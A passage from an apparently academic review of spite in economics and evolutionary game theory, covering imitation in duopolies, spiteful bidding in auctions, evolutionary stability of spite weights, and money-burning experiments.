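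Firms can reach this outcome without wanting to hurt anybody. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) showed that identical firms end up at the Walrasian outcome, in which the price equals the cost of making another unit, if they copy the output of whichever firm made the most profit, apart from occasional experiments. In the two-firm market, each firm then produces 6.

With the same numbers, both firms start at an output of 4, and one of them tries 5. It earns 15 and its rival earns 12, so the rival copies it, and both then earn 10. One of them then tries 6 and earns 6 while the other earns 5, so the other copies it, and both earn nothing. If one firm now tries 7, it loses 7 while its rival loses 6. If it tries 5, it earns 5 while its rival earns 6. Either way, it returns to 6. The firms lost all their profit because they judged each output by whether it earned more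 than the rival's and ignored how the change affected them both.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to a wider class of games, including contests for a prize and the use of common resources. Imitation can therefore produce relative-payoff behaviour in settings where no buyer benefits from it.

Vega-Redondo's result depends on the firms being identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that the slightest difference in costs undermines it. In the long run, the firms then spend some of their time at every outcome in which they all produce the same amount. Presumably this happens because a firm with lower costs can earn the most even after moving away from the Walrasian output, and the others then copy it. When Apesteguia and colleagues ran experiments, however, the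 Walrasian outcome still predicted the subjects' behaviour well. Friedman, Huck and colleagues describe subjects as attracted to imitation initially, which suggests that experience weakens the habit, so the prediction may not hold indefinitely.

### Spiteful bidding in auctions

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder can do no better than bid what the object is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, and she wants to win whenever that price is below her value.

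This argument fails for a spiteful bidder, because a losing bid can set the price the winner pays. Suppose she values a vase at 40 and her rival values it at 90. If both bid their values, he pays 40 and gains 50. If she bids 70, he pays 70 and gains only 20, while she loses nothing. Her risk is that he values the vase at less than she supposed. If he bids 60, she wins and pays 60 for something worth 40 to her.

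*The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) shows how far above her value she should bid. Suppose the rival bids his true value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she has a spite weight of 1, her best bid is 70, halfway between her value of 40 and 100. Compared with bidding 40, this costs her 4.5 on average, because 30% of the time she wins at a price averaging 15 above her value. It costs the rival 13.5 on average, so her payoff relative to his rises by 9. The seller receives 13.5 more. The total loss is therefore only 4.5, and it arises because the vase sometimes goes to the person who values it less.

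If both bidders have the same positive spite weight s, each bids

[(1 + s) × value + 100s] / (1 + 2s)

At s = 1, a bidder with a value of 40 now bids 60 instead of 70. She is more cautious because outbidding a rival who has also overbid would save him from a loss. Bidders with low values overbid the most. Someone with a value of 0 bids 33.3, while someone with a value of 100 bids 100, since nobody is likely to beat her and pay the price she sets. If the two values are 40 and 50, the bids are 60 and 66.7, and the winner pays 60 for an object worth 50 to her.

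When bidders are equally spiteful in this model, the one who values the object more still bids more and wins it, so spite transfers surplus to the seller without destroying any. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* finds that when bidders differ in how spiteful they are, the object can go to someone who values it less, even if there are only two bidders.

Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, also derive equilibria for equally spiteful bidders. Like Morgan and colleagues, they find that bids in a second-price auction do not depend on the number of bidders, a result they call surprising. The number is irrelevant because a small change in a bid matters only if it changes who wins or what the winner pays. Both cases involve only one rival, and everyone else has bid less.

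Both models predict that the seller earns more from a second-price auction than from a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. In a first-price auction, spite makes people bid closer to their values but never above them. For two bidders with values between 0 and 100, the formulas in Morgan and colleagues give these average revenues:

| Spite weight of both bidders | First-price | Second-price |
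|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| Unlimited | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The winner's value averages 66.7 in every row, so the bidders' joint gain is 66.7 minus the seller's revenue. In a second-price auction, this gain shrinks from 33.3 to 11.1 as the spite weight rises from 0 to 1. It disappears in the last row, where bidders care only about their rivals' losses. Brandt and colleagues find that first-price and second-price auctions raise equal revenue only when bidders are purely self-interested or purely malicious. They also find that revealing everyone's values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones.

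Neither model requires malice. A firm that cares only about its own future profits might still overbid for a radio licence, because a competitor that overpays will be weaker afterwards. It would then bid as if it had a positive spite weight.

### Why people overbid in the laboratory

Subjects in experiments bid above their values in second-price auctions, and economists disagree about why. The main proposed explanations are spite, joy of winning (pleasure in victory itself), and error.

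Risk aversion is the usual explanation for high bids in first-price auctions, but it does little to explain bids above value in second-price auctions. Bidding one's value in a second-price auction is the best choice whatever the others do, so a cautious person has no reason to bid differently. *An Externality-Robust Auction* notes that most behavioural models fail for this reason, and that spite has received much attention because it can explain these bids. Morgan and colleagues consider it an advantage that a single spite weight can account for high bids in both kinds of auction.

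Morgan and colleagues' evidence against joy of winning is weaker than it looks. If winning were worth a fixed bonus, everyone would raise their bids by about the same amount, and people with very low values would bid more than the object was worth to them, even in first-price auctions. Holt and Sherman's data from two-bidder first-price auctions instead show bids of about two-thirds of value, with no fixed addition. The spite model predicts exactly this at s = 1. But Morgan and colleagues prove that a standard model of risk aversion predicts the same bids in every first-price auction, so these data cannot show that spite is the cause. The data also don't directly test joy of winning in second-price auctions, where it could still matter.

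Overbidding in second-price auctions may be a mistake rather than spite, because it rarely loses the bidder money. A person who bids 70 for something worth 40 to her loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between 40 and 70. If it is lower, she wins and pays less than 40, and if it is higher, she loses the auction and pays nothing. She may come to believe that high bids improve her chances at almost no cost. Subjects overbid far less in English auctions, where the price rises openly until one bidder remains and each bidder can see it pass her value.

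Spite can also explain some of that difference. When three or more bidders remain in an English auction, dropping out does not set the final price, so in Morgan and colleagues' model spiteful bidders leave at their true values until only two remain. The last two then overbid as they would in a sealed auction. With only two bidders from the start, the model therefore predicts the same bids in both formats. If two-bidder English auctions also produced less overbidding than two-bidder sealed auctions, something other than spite, most obviously error, would have to explain the difference.

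The most direct evidence for spite comes from experiments in which bidders know each other's values. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* predicts that a bidder who knows her rival has the higher value will overbid, since she can raise his price with less risk of winning. The rival should respond by bidding below his own value, so that she risks winning and overpaying. The experimental results were broadly consistent with the model. The rival's underbidding is hard to explain by joy of winning, which would push both bids up.

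*Spite vs. risk* (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2021) compared spite with risk aversion in an auction where losers pay their own bids and the winner pays the second-highest. The two motives predict different bids, and spite explained the observed bids convincingly. The working-paper version adds that a separate measure of subjects' spite was consistent with how they bid. This is good evidence against risk aversion as the main cause, but the comparison did not include error as a possible explanation, and the payment rule makes this a different game from an ordinary second-price auction.

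In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) left second-price auctions out of two meta-analyses of destructive behaviour because they could find no clear rule for telling spiteful bids from other overbids. They find it a compelling explanation that bidders are under the illusion that overbidding improves their chances at little cost, and cite a 2008 experiment by Cooper and Fang in support. *An Externality-Robust Auction* cites the same experiment as evidence of spite. Subjects probably overbid for several motives, in a mix that varies between them. If so, overbidding alone is poor evidence of how spiteful people are.

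As a better test, Morgan and colleagues suggest having people bid in first-price auctions against computers that copy human bids, since spite should weaken when there is no person to hurt. In a second-price auction, someone who misunderstands the rules should overbid against a computer as much as against a person. Joy of winning might also fade against a machine, but it should raise high and low bids equally, whereas spite should mostly raise the bids of people who expect to lose.

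## How a known willingness to harm can deter exploitation

In Tullock's contest, spite cost a player money because a selfish rival cut its effort only a little in response. In some other games, rivals concede much more, and the spiteful player ends up richer.

### The rejection threshold

Suppose a proposer and a responder play the ultimatum game over 10 units. If the proposer offers x, a responder with spite weight s gets a utility of x − s(10 − x) from accepting and 0 from rejecting. She therefore rejects any offer below

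10s/(1 + s)

For s = 0.5 this is 3.33. A selfish proposer who knows her weight offers her 3.33 and keeps 6.67, although he would have offered a selfish responder as little as possible. But her utility from the deal is 0, the same as from no deal, because her dislike of his 6.67 cancels out her pleasure in her own 3.33.

A selfish responder cannot get this result by making threats. Once she is offered 1, accepting is better than getting nothing, so a proposer who knows she is selfish will ignore her threats. The spiteful responder would actually reject the offer, so she doesn't need to threaten. Economists call this a commitment advantage. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling in 1960 and Robert Frank in 1987.

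The responder's preference is fixed, but whether she does harm depends on the offer. Rejecting an offer of 1 destroys 9 units of the proposer's money for each unit she gives up, while rejecting an offer of 4 destroys 1.5. With s = 0.5, she rejects only if each unit she gives up destroys at least 2 of his, so she rejects the first offer and accepts the second. The proposer protects himself by offering more, which raises the amount she loses by rejecting.

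A willingness to harm deters exploitation only if the harm depends on what the other party does. A person with s above 1/6 will give up 1 to destroy 6 of her victim's payoff however generous he has been, so her spite gives him no reason to be generous. Similarly, a responder who rejected every offer would give the proposer no reason to offer more, since he would end up with nothing whether he offered 1 or 9.

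The proposer does not need to know why the responder would reject. An inequality-averse responder with α = 1 has the same threshold of 3.33. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* attributes real proposers' generous offers to self-interest, since proposers expect responders to reject low offers. Proposers' self-interest does not explain why human responders reject them.

### Preferences that act and payoffs that count

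If spite brings in more money, selection might favour it even in a large population. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. Selection acts on behaviour itself in the older, direct approach, whereas here individuals inherit preferences and choose whatever action those preferences favour, given what they know about the other player. Selection then favours the preferences whose holders earn higher material payoffs, regardless of how satisfied those holders are with the outcome.

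In the two-firm market, a firm's profit depends heavily on how much its rival produces. Suppose each firm knows the other's spite weight. A firm with s = 1 produces 6 whatever its rival does. A selfish rival's best reply is to produce 3, which leaves a margin of 3. The spiteful firm then earns 18 and the selfish one 9, whereas each would earn 16 if both were selfish.

| Spite weights | Outputs | Profits |
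|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 1 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 1 and 1 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| 1/3 and 0 | 4.8 and 3.6 | 17.3 and 13.0 |
| 1/3 and 1 | 4 and 6 | 8 and 12 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 13.5 |

Against a selfish rival, a firm earns the most with s = 1. But as firms with s = 1 become common, they meet each other more often, and both earn nothing when they do. Against a firm with s = 1, a firm does best with a weight of 0, earning 9. When both weights evolve, the stable value is 1/3. In a population of firms with this weight, each earns 13.5, while a selfish mutant earns about 13 and a mutant with s = 1 earns 12.

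The spite weight of 1/3 is stable even in an infinite population with random matching, whereas the weight of 1/(N − 1) that came from competition within a finite population approaches zero as N grows. A firm gains here because its rival backs down, and it would gain just as much if the rival's losses did not improve the firm's relative position.

It also leaves every firm poorer. Each would earn 16 if all were selfish, but a firm that became selfish on its own would lose about 0.5. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* proves that, in symmetric interactions with a stable equilibrium, more altruism within a group never lowers the group's total payoff. More spite shared by everyone therefore cannot raise the total, even though spite can protect one party from another.

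### Rivals who give way and rivals who respond in kind

Spite is profitable in the two-firm market because a firm's best response to a rival's higher output is to produce less. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. If the best response to more of an action is also more of it, the actions are strategic complements. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1998), Bester and Güth concluded that whether selection favours altruistic or selfish attitudes depends on which of these two kinds of interaction individuals are in.

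In the standard version of this model, each player chooses an effort level and receives

own effort × (m + k × the other's effort − own effort)

The two-firm market is the case m = 12 and k = −1. Efforts are substitutes when k is negative and complements when k is positive. The stable weight on the other player's payoff is k/(2 − k), which is −1/3 for k = −1 (the spite weight of 1/3) and +1/3 for k = 0.5 (goodwill). *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game* (Cheikbossian and Peña, 2026) rederives this formula with newer methods.

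With k = 0.5 and m still 12, the players might be business partners whose efforts make each other more productive. Two selfish partners each choose an effort of 8 and receive 64. If one of them is known to have a spite weight of 1/3, she works less, her partner responds by working less, and she receives about 62.9. If both instead have a goodwill weight of 1/3, each chooses an effort of 9 and receives 67.5.

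Bester and Güth's model allowed only altruism and selfishness. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle and Possajennikov each extended it in 2000 to explain stable spite in interactions where one player's effort reduces the other's payoff. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov finds that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. Heller and Mohlin cite a 2007 result by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel that preferences which depart from one's own payoff can bring a commitment advantage in nearly all games. This result doesn't favour spite in particular, since the departure can equally be towards goodwill.

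In the formula above, players whose efforts are substitutable also harm each other through those efforts. Cheikbossian and Peña separate the two properties by studying a public good, where each person's effort benefits everyone. If one person's effort can easily replace another's, a spiteful person contributes less and her partners make up part of the difference, so she saves more effort than she loses in benefits. In one of their two-player examples, the stable spite weight is 0.25. When efforts are more complementary, they find goodwill of about 0.17 instead. So spite can evolve among people who benefit from each other's efforts, as long as they respond to a shirker by working harder.

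They also find that spite may not settle at a single value. When efforts are very close substitutes, selection first pushes the population towards a spite weight of about 0.67, then splits it into coexisting types, some more spiteful than others. In larger groups, each person's preferences affect the others' behaviour less, so the stable weight moves towards 0. With one set of parameters, it falls from about 0.52 in pairs to 0.20 in groups of four.

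Tullock's contest falls between strategic substitutes and strategic complements. If two selfish players each spend 25 and one raises its spending slightly, the other's best reply is still almost exactly 25. A slightly spiteful player therefore spends more without getting its opponent to spend noticeably less.

### What the opponent must know and be able to do

All of these results assume that players know each other's preferences. If the selfish firm cannot tell that its rival has s = 1, it goes on producing 4. The spiteful firm still produces 6, the margin falls to 2, and it earns 12 instead of 16. Suppose that the selfish firm sometimes detects the rival's weight and otherwise assumes that the rival is selfish too. Then spite pays only if detection is likely enough:

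| Spite weight | Profit if the rival knows | Profit if the rival does not know | Pays if detection is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 8% |
| 1/3 | 17.3 | 15.6 | 26% |
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 67% |

A selfish firm earns 16 in every case, and the 16.0 in the first row is rounded from 15.96. Mild spite needs much less detection than extreme spite, because a small departure from the most profitable output reduces profit very little. This agrees with Friedman and Singh's 2009 finding, mentioned by Heller and Mohlin, that vengefulness may survive if observation is at least somewhat informative. Possajennikov finds that only selfish preferences are stable when there is no information about individual opponents.

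The ultimatum game shows why a general reputation is not enough. Suppose proposers cannot tell responders apart, the lowest possible offer is 1, and some responders have s = 0.5 while the rest are selfish. If fewer than about 26% are spiteful, a selfish proposer does best to offer 1 and risk rejection. Selfish responders then get 1 and spiteful ones get nothing. If more than about 26% are spiteful, he offers everyone 3.33, so selfish responders get as much as spiteful ones even though they would accept less. Either way, a spiteful responder does no better than a selfish one.

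Knowledge of preferences can also work against spite. Heller and Mohlin report that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if players observe each other's preferences with a high enough probability, only outcomes with the highest possible total payoff are stable. This seems to contradict the stable weight of 1/3, since two firms with that weight earn a total of 27 but could earn 36 by producing 3 each.

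The difference arises because the two-firm model allows only mutants with preferences of the form "own payoff minus s times the other's", while Dekel and colleagues allow mutants with any preferences. A mutant could behave like everyone else when it meets an ordinary firm, earning 13.5, but produce 3 when it meets another mutant, earning 18. Robson described this effect in 1990 as a secret handshake. So spite is stable in the two-firm market partly because the model leaves out the mutants that would displace it. How much this matters in practice depends on whether such finely conditional preferences could arise. A simple disposition to resent others' gains seems much easier to inherit.

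#### Faking spite

Visible signs of spite may be false. Suppose a selfish firm convinces its rival that it has s = 1. The rival cuts its output to 3, and the impostor responds with its most profitable output, 4.5, and earns 20.25, more than the 18 that a truly spiteful firm would earn. Impostors should therefore spread until rivals stop believing the signs, and after that real spite brings no advantage either.

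Supporters of the indirect approach usually reply that feelings show in the face. Heller and Mohlin quote Robson and Samuelson's objection that facial signals and their connection with feelings also evolved. Animals often mimic one another, and people mislead others about their intentions. A model that assumes that signals are honest therefore leaves out part of what it needs to explain.

Heller and Mohlin's own model lets deception evolve alongside preferences. Greater cognitive ability lowers an individual's payoff but gives it some chance of deceiving less able opponents about its intentions. Two individuals know each other's preferences if deception fails or if they are equally able. In nearly all games, only efficient outcomes are stable in this model. Stability also requires the gain from deviating to be smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the payoff lost to extra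 ability divided by the chance that it fools the least able opponents.

For two firms that produce 3 each, the gain from deviating is 20.25 − 18, or 2.25. If deception costs less than this, cooperation between them breaks down, but the model does not predict that spite will replace it. The model may have no stable outcome with a single type of behaviour.

#### Opponents who cannot adjust, or can leave

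Spite deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and can react to it. If a contract obliges the selfish firm to produce 4, that firm cannot back down, and a firm with s = 1 earns only 12 even if its preferences are public. The same problem arises if the rival reacts too slowly, so preferences must stay the same long enough for others to learn to accommodate them.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who gradually adjusted their strategies. A selfish learner kept any change that raised its own payoff. The alternative learner tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two were doing about equally well, and otherwise tried to reduce the difference between their payoffs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6% of runs. When one of the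 two used the alternative rule instead, most pairs cooperated, because that learner found strategies that made cooperation the selfish player's best response.

The alternative rule regularly displaced selfish learning when learning rules changed much more slowly than strategies, but selfish learning won when both changed at similar speeds. The alternative rule aims for a high total payoff, so it is not spite, though it sometimes lowers both payoffs to reduce inequality. Its success, like that of open spite in the two-firm market, depends on the opponent adapting to it.

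A proposer who can choose among several responders will avoid the one who insists on 3.33 and make a low offer to a selfish one. The responder's known spite then loses her a partner. It protects her only if the proposer needs her agreement, or if partners are hard to find.

### How deterrence turns into waste

So far the proposer has been selfish. A spiteful proposer also has a limit, because he would rather destroy the 10 units than see the responder get too much of them. If his weight is s, he will give up at most 10/(1 + s). When both sides have the same weight, the splits that both accept run from 10s/(1 + s) to 10/(1 + s) for the responder, a range of

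10(1 − s)/(1 + s)

With s = 0 the range is 10, so both prefer any split to no deal. With s = 0.5 only splits that give the responder between 3.33 and 6.67 are acceptable to both. With s = 1 the range shrinks to a single point, the equal split.

If each side knew everything about the other, a narrow range would be no obstacle, since they could still agree on a split inside it. But people rarely know exactly what the other side would settle for. Suppose that the responder will receive some amount from elsewhere if the talks fail, that only she knows how much, and that every amount from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The proposer gets nothing if the talks fail. A deal would create 10 units, which is more than she could get elsewhere, so every failure wastes something. If he makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and both have weight s, his best offer succeeds with probability (1 − s)/(2 − s):

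| s | Splits acceptable to both, without an outside payment | Width of the range | Chance of a deal with a private outside payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2 to 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 3.33 to 6.67 | 3.33 | 33% |
| 1 | 5 only | 0 | 0% |

Selfish bargainers already fail to agree half the time, because the proposer risks rejection by holding out for a better share. Spite makes failure more likely because the responder demands more and the proposer is less willing to make concessions for a deal that also benefits the responder.

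Selection can push bargainers towards these higher weights. This happens in the version without outside payments if everybody plays both roles and can see the other player's weight. In a population with s = 0.5, responders get 3.33. A mutant with s = 1 gets 5 as a responder and does as well as anyone else as a proposer, so its type spreads. A deal is possible as long as the product of the two players' weights is at most 1, so weights stop rising only when everybody has s = 1 and every split is equal. No surplus is lost at that point, but nobody prefers a deal to no deal, so even a little private information can prevent agreement. In the table, bargainers with s = 1 never reach a deal.

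### Whether spite can produce fairness

An equal split that rests on mutual spite looks like fairness from outside. Forber and Smead proposed in 2014 that such spite might be part of how fair behaviour evolved. Players in their model inherit a strategy for the ultimatum game, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The players do not anticipate anything or observe each other's preferences.

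Since a proposer can offer half or a tenth, and a responder can accept or reject the low offer, there are four strategies. Takers make low offers and accept anything. Spiteful players make low offers but reject them from others. Lenient fair players offer half and accept anything, while strict fair players offer half and reject low offers. If two players divide 10 units twice, each proposing once, the strategy in the left-hand column receives:

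| | Against a taker | Against a spiteful player | Against a lenient fair player | Against a strict fair player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker | 10 | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Spiteful | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| Lenient fair | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict fair | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A spiteful player never earns more than a taker against the same opponent, so selection eliminates spite when players meet at random. In Forber and Smead's simulations with random meetings, about 71% of populations ended up with only takers, and the rest became a mixture of lenient and strict fair players.

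This changes if players are more likely to meet unlike types. Suppose each player is matched with a different type with probability r, and otherwise with a random opponent. In a population of takers with a few spiteful players, a spiteful player nearly always meets a taker and earns 9. A taker earns 10 against other takers but only 1 against a spiteful player, whom it meets in a fraction r of its games, so it averages 10 − 9r. Spite therefore spreads when r exceeds 1/9. Forber and Smead calculate that small population size alone gives an r of 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of players, so it exceeds 1/9 only in populations of fewer than 10.

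Once takers are gone, lenient fair players do well among spiteful ones. A spiteful player accepts a fair offer, so a lenient fair player earns 6 against it, while a taker earns 1. At r = 0.15, the population settles at about 54% spiteful and 46% lenient fair players. Such mixed populations raise the average share of fair offers across all populations from 29% to 61%. But their members average only about 7.6 each, compared with 10 in a population of only takers or only fair players. When unlike types meet even more often, at r = 0.3, spiteful players become more common and the share of fair offers falls to about 44%.

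With mutation, fair offers depend even more on spite. In a fair population, strict players lose a little by rejecting the occasional low offer, so lenient players gradually replace them, and takers then invade. With a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000 and random meetings, every simulated population ended up almost entirely takers, and only about 0.1% of offers were fair. At r = 0.15, every population ended up with the mixture of spiteful and lenient fair players, and about 47% of offers were fair.

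Forber and Smead argue that the threat of punishment does not keep this mixture stable, because low offers are common and nobody has reason to expect fair ones. They attribute its stability to the relative advantage that spite gains when players of different types meet. They are right about the motive, since no player makes a fair offer out of fear, but rejection still has some of the effect of a threat. Takers fail in the mixed population largely because spiteful players reject their low offers. These rejections help fair players persist under selection, just as the prospect of rejection would lead a calculating proposer to offer more.

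A bigger weakness is that the model gives every type the same r, however rare the other types are. If 1% of players are spiteful and r is 0.15, takers meet spiteful players in about 16% of their games, so each spiteful player would have to play about 16 times as many games as each taker. Forber and Smead acknowledge that a uniform r is an idealisation and may not suit every mechanism, for instance when players seek out types other than their own.

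#### When agents choose their partners

*Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (2021), which Forber and Smead wrote with Fulker and Riedl, addresses this problem. Its model has no built-in r, because agents learn from their payoffs whom to visit. When two social agents meet, each gets 1. A spiteful agent gives up c to reduce its partner's payoff by b, where b + c = 1. All agents come to prefer visiting social agents. Spiteful agents therefore spend most of their time with social partners, while social agents receive visits from both types.

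In a simplified version of the model, a single spiteful agent can take over the population if 3b − c > 2, which means the harm must be more than three times the cost. In the full simulations, with populations of up to 50, spite also took over whenever the harm was large enough relative to the cost. Once spite takes over, everyone earns nothing from their meetings.

Spite does not deter exploitation here. Others respond to a spiteful agent by staying away, and it cannot reward good treatment because it harms every partner alike. Spite spreads only because agents copy whoever has the higher average payoff per meeting. A spiteful agent has few meetings, but most are with social partners, so its average is high. When agents instead copied whoever had the higher total payoff, spite quickly died out. It also failed to take over when agents were very slow to forget old partners. Whether average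 or total payoff is the better measure depends on the setting. Someone who compares hourly wages might copy a spiteful colleague, but an animal's reproduction presumably depends on the total food it gets.

#### When players favour their own kind

*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) returns to the ultimatum game and lets players meet at random. Each of the four strategies comes in a prejudiced and an unprejudiced form. Prejudiced players recognise one another, offer each other more and demand less. They offer unprejudiced players less and demand more from them. Patra and colleagues set the strength of this adjustment, e, in advance, so it does not evolve.

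When players divide 10 units, with a low offer of 1 and a fair offer of 5, spite remains rare while e is below 2. Above 2, it jumps to about half of a large population under strong selection, and almost everybody is prejudiced. The threshold is half the difference between the two offers. Two prejudiced spiteful players offer each other 1 + e and demand 5 − e, so they reach deals only once e reaches 2. Below that value, they destroy all 10 units whenever they meet.

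Patra and colleagues seem to overstate the jump's significance when they interpret it as a warning that antisocial behaviour can appear without notice. Once nearly everyone is prejudiced, a player classed as spiteful has very few outsiders to harm. It almost always meets someone it favours, and both accept each other's offers. Whether it would demand 5 from an outsider therefore hardly affects its payoff, and prejudiced takers do equally well. This probably explains why the spiteful share stops at about half.

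This result depends on the in-group favouritism. Patra and colleagues report that spite did not rise sharply when prejudiced players were hostile to outsiders but treated their own group no better than before, though they don't give detailed results for this comparison. The model also assumes that players meet only once, have no memory and can always tell who is prejudiced. It assumes, too, that offers within the group become more generous as prejudice increases, from 3 at the threshold towards 5.

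## Experiments in which people pay to lower others' payoffs

Models can show which spite weight would be stable, but experiments are needed to test whether people behave as if they had one. Most of these experiments are variations on the burning offer, in which a subject learns what an anonymous stranger has, or can expect to have, and decides whether to destroy some of it. The share of subjects who destroy something depends heavily on whether the stranger is richer, whether he can retaliate and whether he will find out what happened.

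### Unequal wealth and unfair gifts

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, deliberately gave some subjects more money than others. Groups of four bet money over ten rounds. Two members received 130 units of an experimental currency per round and the other two received 100. The favoured pair then got a gift of 500 units, and everybody knew they had been chosen only because they came first in alphabetical order. By then the favoured players had about £11 each on average and the others about £6. All four players then decided, anonymously and at the same time, how much of the others' money to eliminate. Eliminating a unit cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units, depending on the session.

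In the main sessions, 62.5% of subjects burned other people's money, and the average subject lost 48.7% of her earnings this way. Confusion explains little of this, since 58% of the subjects who seemed to understand the rules and had heard an extra spoken explanation still burned money.

A price of 0.25 did not end most burning, contrary to Zizzo and Oswald's expectation. Subjects burned about 525 units each at that price, the highest, and about 940 at each of the three lower prices. The share of subjects who burned at all did not depend on the price. Burning 525 units at the highest price cost a subject about 131 units, more than the 94 it cost to burn 940 units at a price of 0.1.

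Zizzo and Oswald consider the constant share of burners an anomaly, since a higher price should put some people off. Spite weights make it less puzzling. Someone with a fixed weight s burns whenever s exceeds the price, so the share would stay constant if few people had weights between 0.02 and 0.25, meaning that most were either quite willing to harm the others or not willing at all.

Subjects mostly burned the money of richer players. About 81% of the poorer subjects and 71% of the richer ones burned at least as much from a wealthier player as from a less wealthy one, across all the other players. Disadvantaged players burned gift money much more than money won by betting, whereas favoured players did the reverse. One favoured player wrote on the questionnaire, "So I fried them first", and Zizzo and Oswald suspect that favoured players expected to be attacked and retaliated in advance.

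The 62.5% therefore includes burning motivated by envy, resentment of the gifts and fear of the other players. It could also include subjects who expected to lose everything and so could burn others' money for free, since no balance could fall below zero. But about 26% of burners and 28% of non-burners ended up with nothing, which suggests that this possibility had little effect.

Zizzo later removed fear of the other players as a motive by letting only a few randomly chosen subjects burn others' money. According to *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021), about half of those chosen still did.

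Celse tested whether people spare those who have earned their advantage. Each of 184 subjects had a richer partner, and only the poorer of the two could pay to destroy the other's money. For instance, a subject with €4 could pay €1 to cut a partner's €32 to €3, leaving them equal. When luck determined the endowments, 32% of subjects destroyed money, compared with 39% when the endowments depended on how fast each person clicked a mouse for a minute. That difference could be due to chance, but those who destroyed money destroyed about twice as much when the endowments were earned.

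Celse expected the opposite. Celse suggests that envy is stronger in people who have made an effort in vain. The pay scales may also explain the result. The poorer players could earn at most €16 however fast they clicked, while their partners could earn €32. Anyone who noticed this might well have thought the richer partner's advantage undeserved.

### Burning between equals

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, introduced the joy-of-destruction game to test whether people destroy others' earnings when nobody has an unfair advantage. Forty students in Tilburg, in pairs that stayed the same throughout, rated magazine advertisements for money. Chance determined whether a student had one, two or three questionnaires to fill in each round, so neither member of a pair could expect to earn more than the other. After each round, each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's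 earnings at no cost to themselves.

In the open version of Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, students could see exactly what their partners had done. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed up to €1.60, so a student who lost money could seldom be sure that the partner was responsible. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Destruction in the open version soon became rare but rose sharply in the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that students in the open version had held back out of fear rather than kindness.

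Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to a pleasure in being nasty. Inequality doesn't seem to explain it, because students with only one questionnaire, who could expect to be poorer than their partners, did not destroy more. Students also did not destroy more after losing more themselves, which counts against simple revenge. But Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that some students may have wanted to get ahead, or expected their partners to destroy their money and acted first. The experiment had only 20 pairs, and because destroying money was free, it does not show that anyone would have paid to do it.

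In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Herrmann made it costly to burn a partner's money and had each pair meet only once. People burned significantly more when chance might have destroyed the victim's money anyway. In the version published in 2011, 25.8% of subjects burned in this hidden treatment and 10% in the open one, according to Jeon and Mago's survey of these experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026). Each unit a subject paid destroyed 5 of the partner's.

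The increase in burning in the hidden treatment suggests that shame or conscience restrains people when the victim will know what they did, and that the random draw gives them an excuse. Fear of later retaliation cannot explain the increase, since there was no later round. If people burned only for the pleasure of doing harm, they should burn less in the hidden treatment, because chance might destroy the money anyway. Suppose chance destroys it a third of the time. Paying 1 then destroys only 3.3 more units on average instead of 5, and the spite weight needed to make burning worthwhile rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

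It is unclear how general this effect is. Staněk and colleagues included open and hidden versions in their experiment with 300 students and found no significant difference between them. They calculate that they had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. Only 8.6% of their students burned when both partners chose at the same time, even though burning was free. Since few students burned in either version, it may be that few wanted to, so having an excuse made little difference.

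### Burning when already ahead

*Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* (Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen, 2011) reports an experiment at the University of Rennes that varied the starting payoffs. One member of each pair, the decider, could pay 10 points (€1.25) to destroy 50 of the other's (€6.25), while the other could do nothing. The starting payoffs, with the decider's listed first, ranged from (50, 600), where the decider was behind, through (50, 50) to (600, 50), where the decider was ahead. Each decider made a series of these choices, one of which counted for real.

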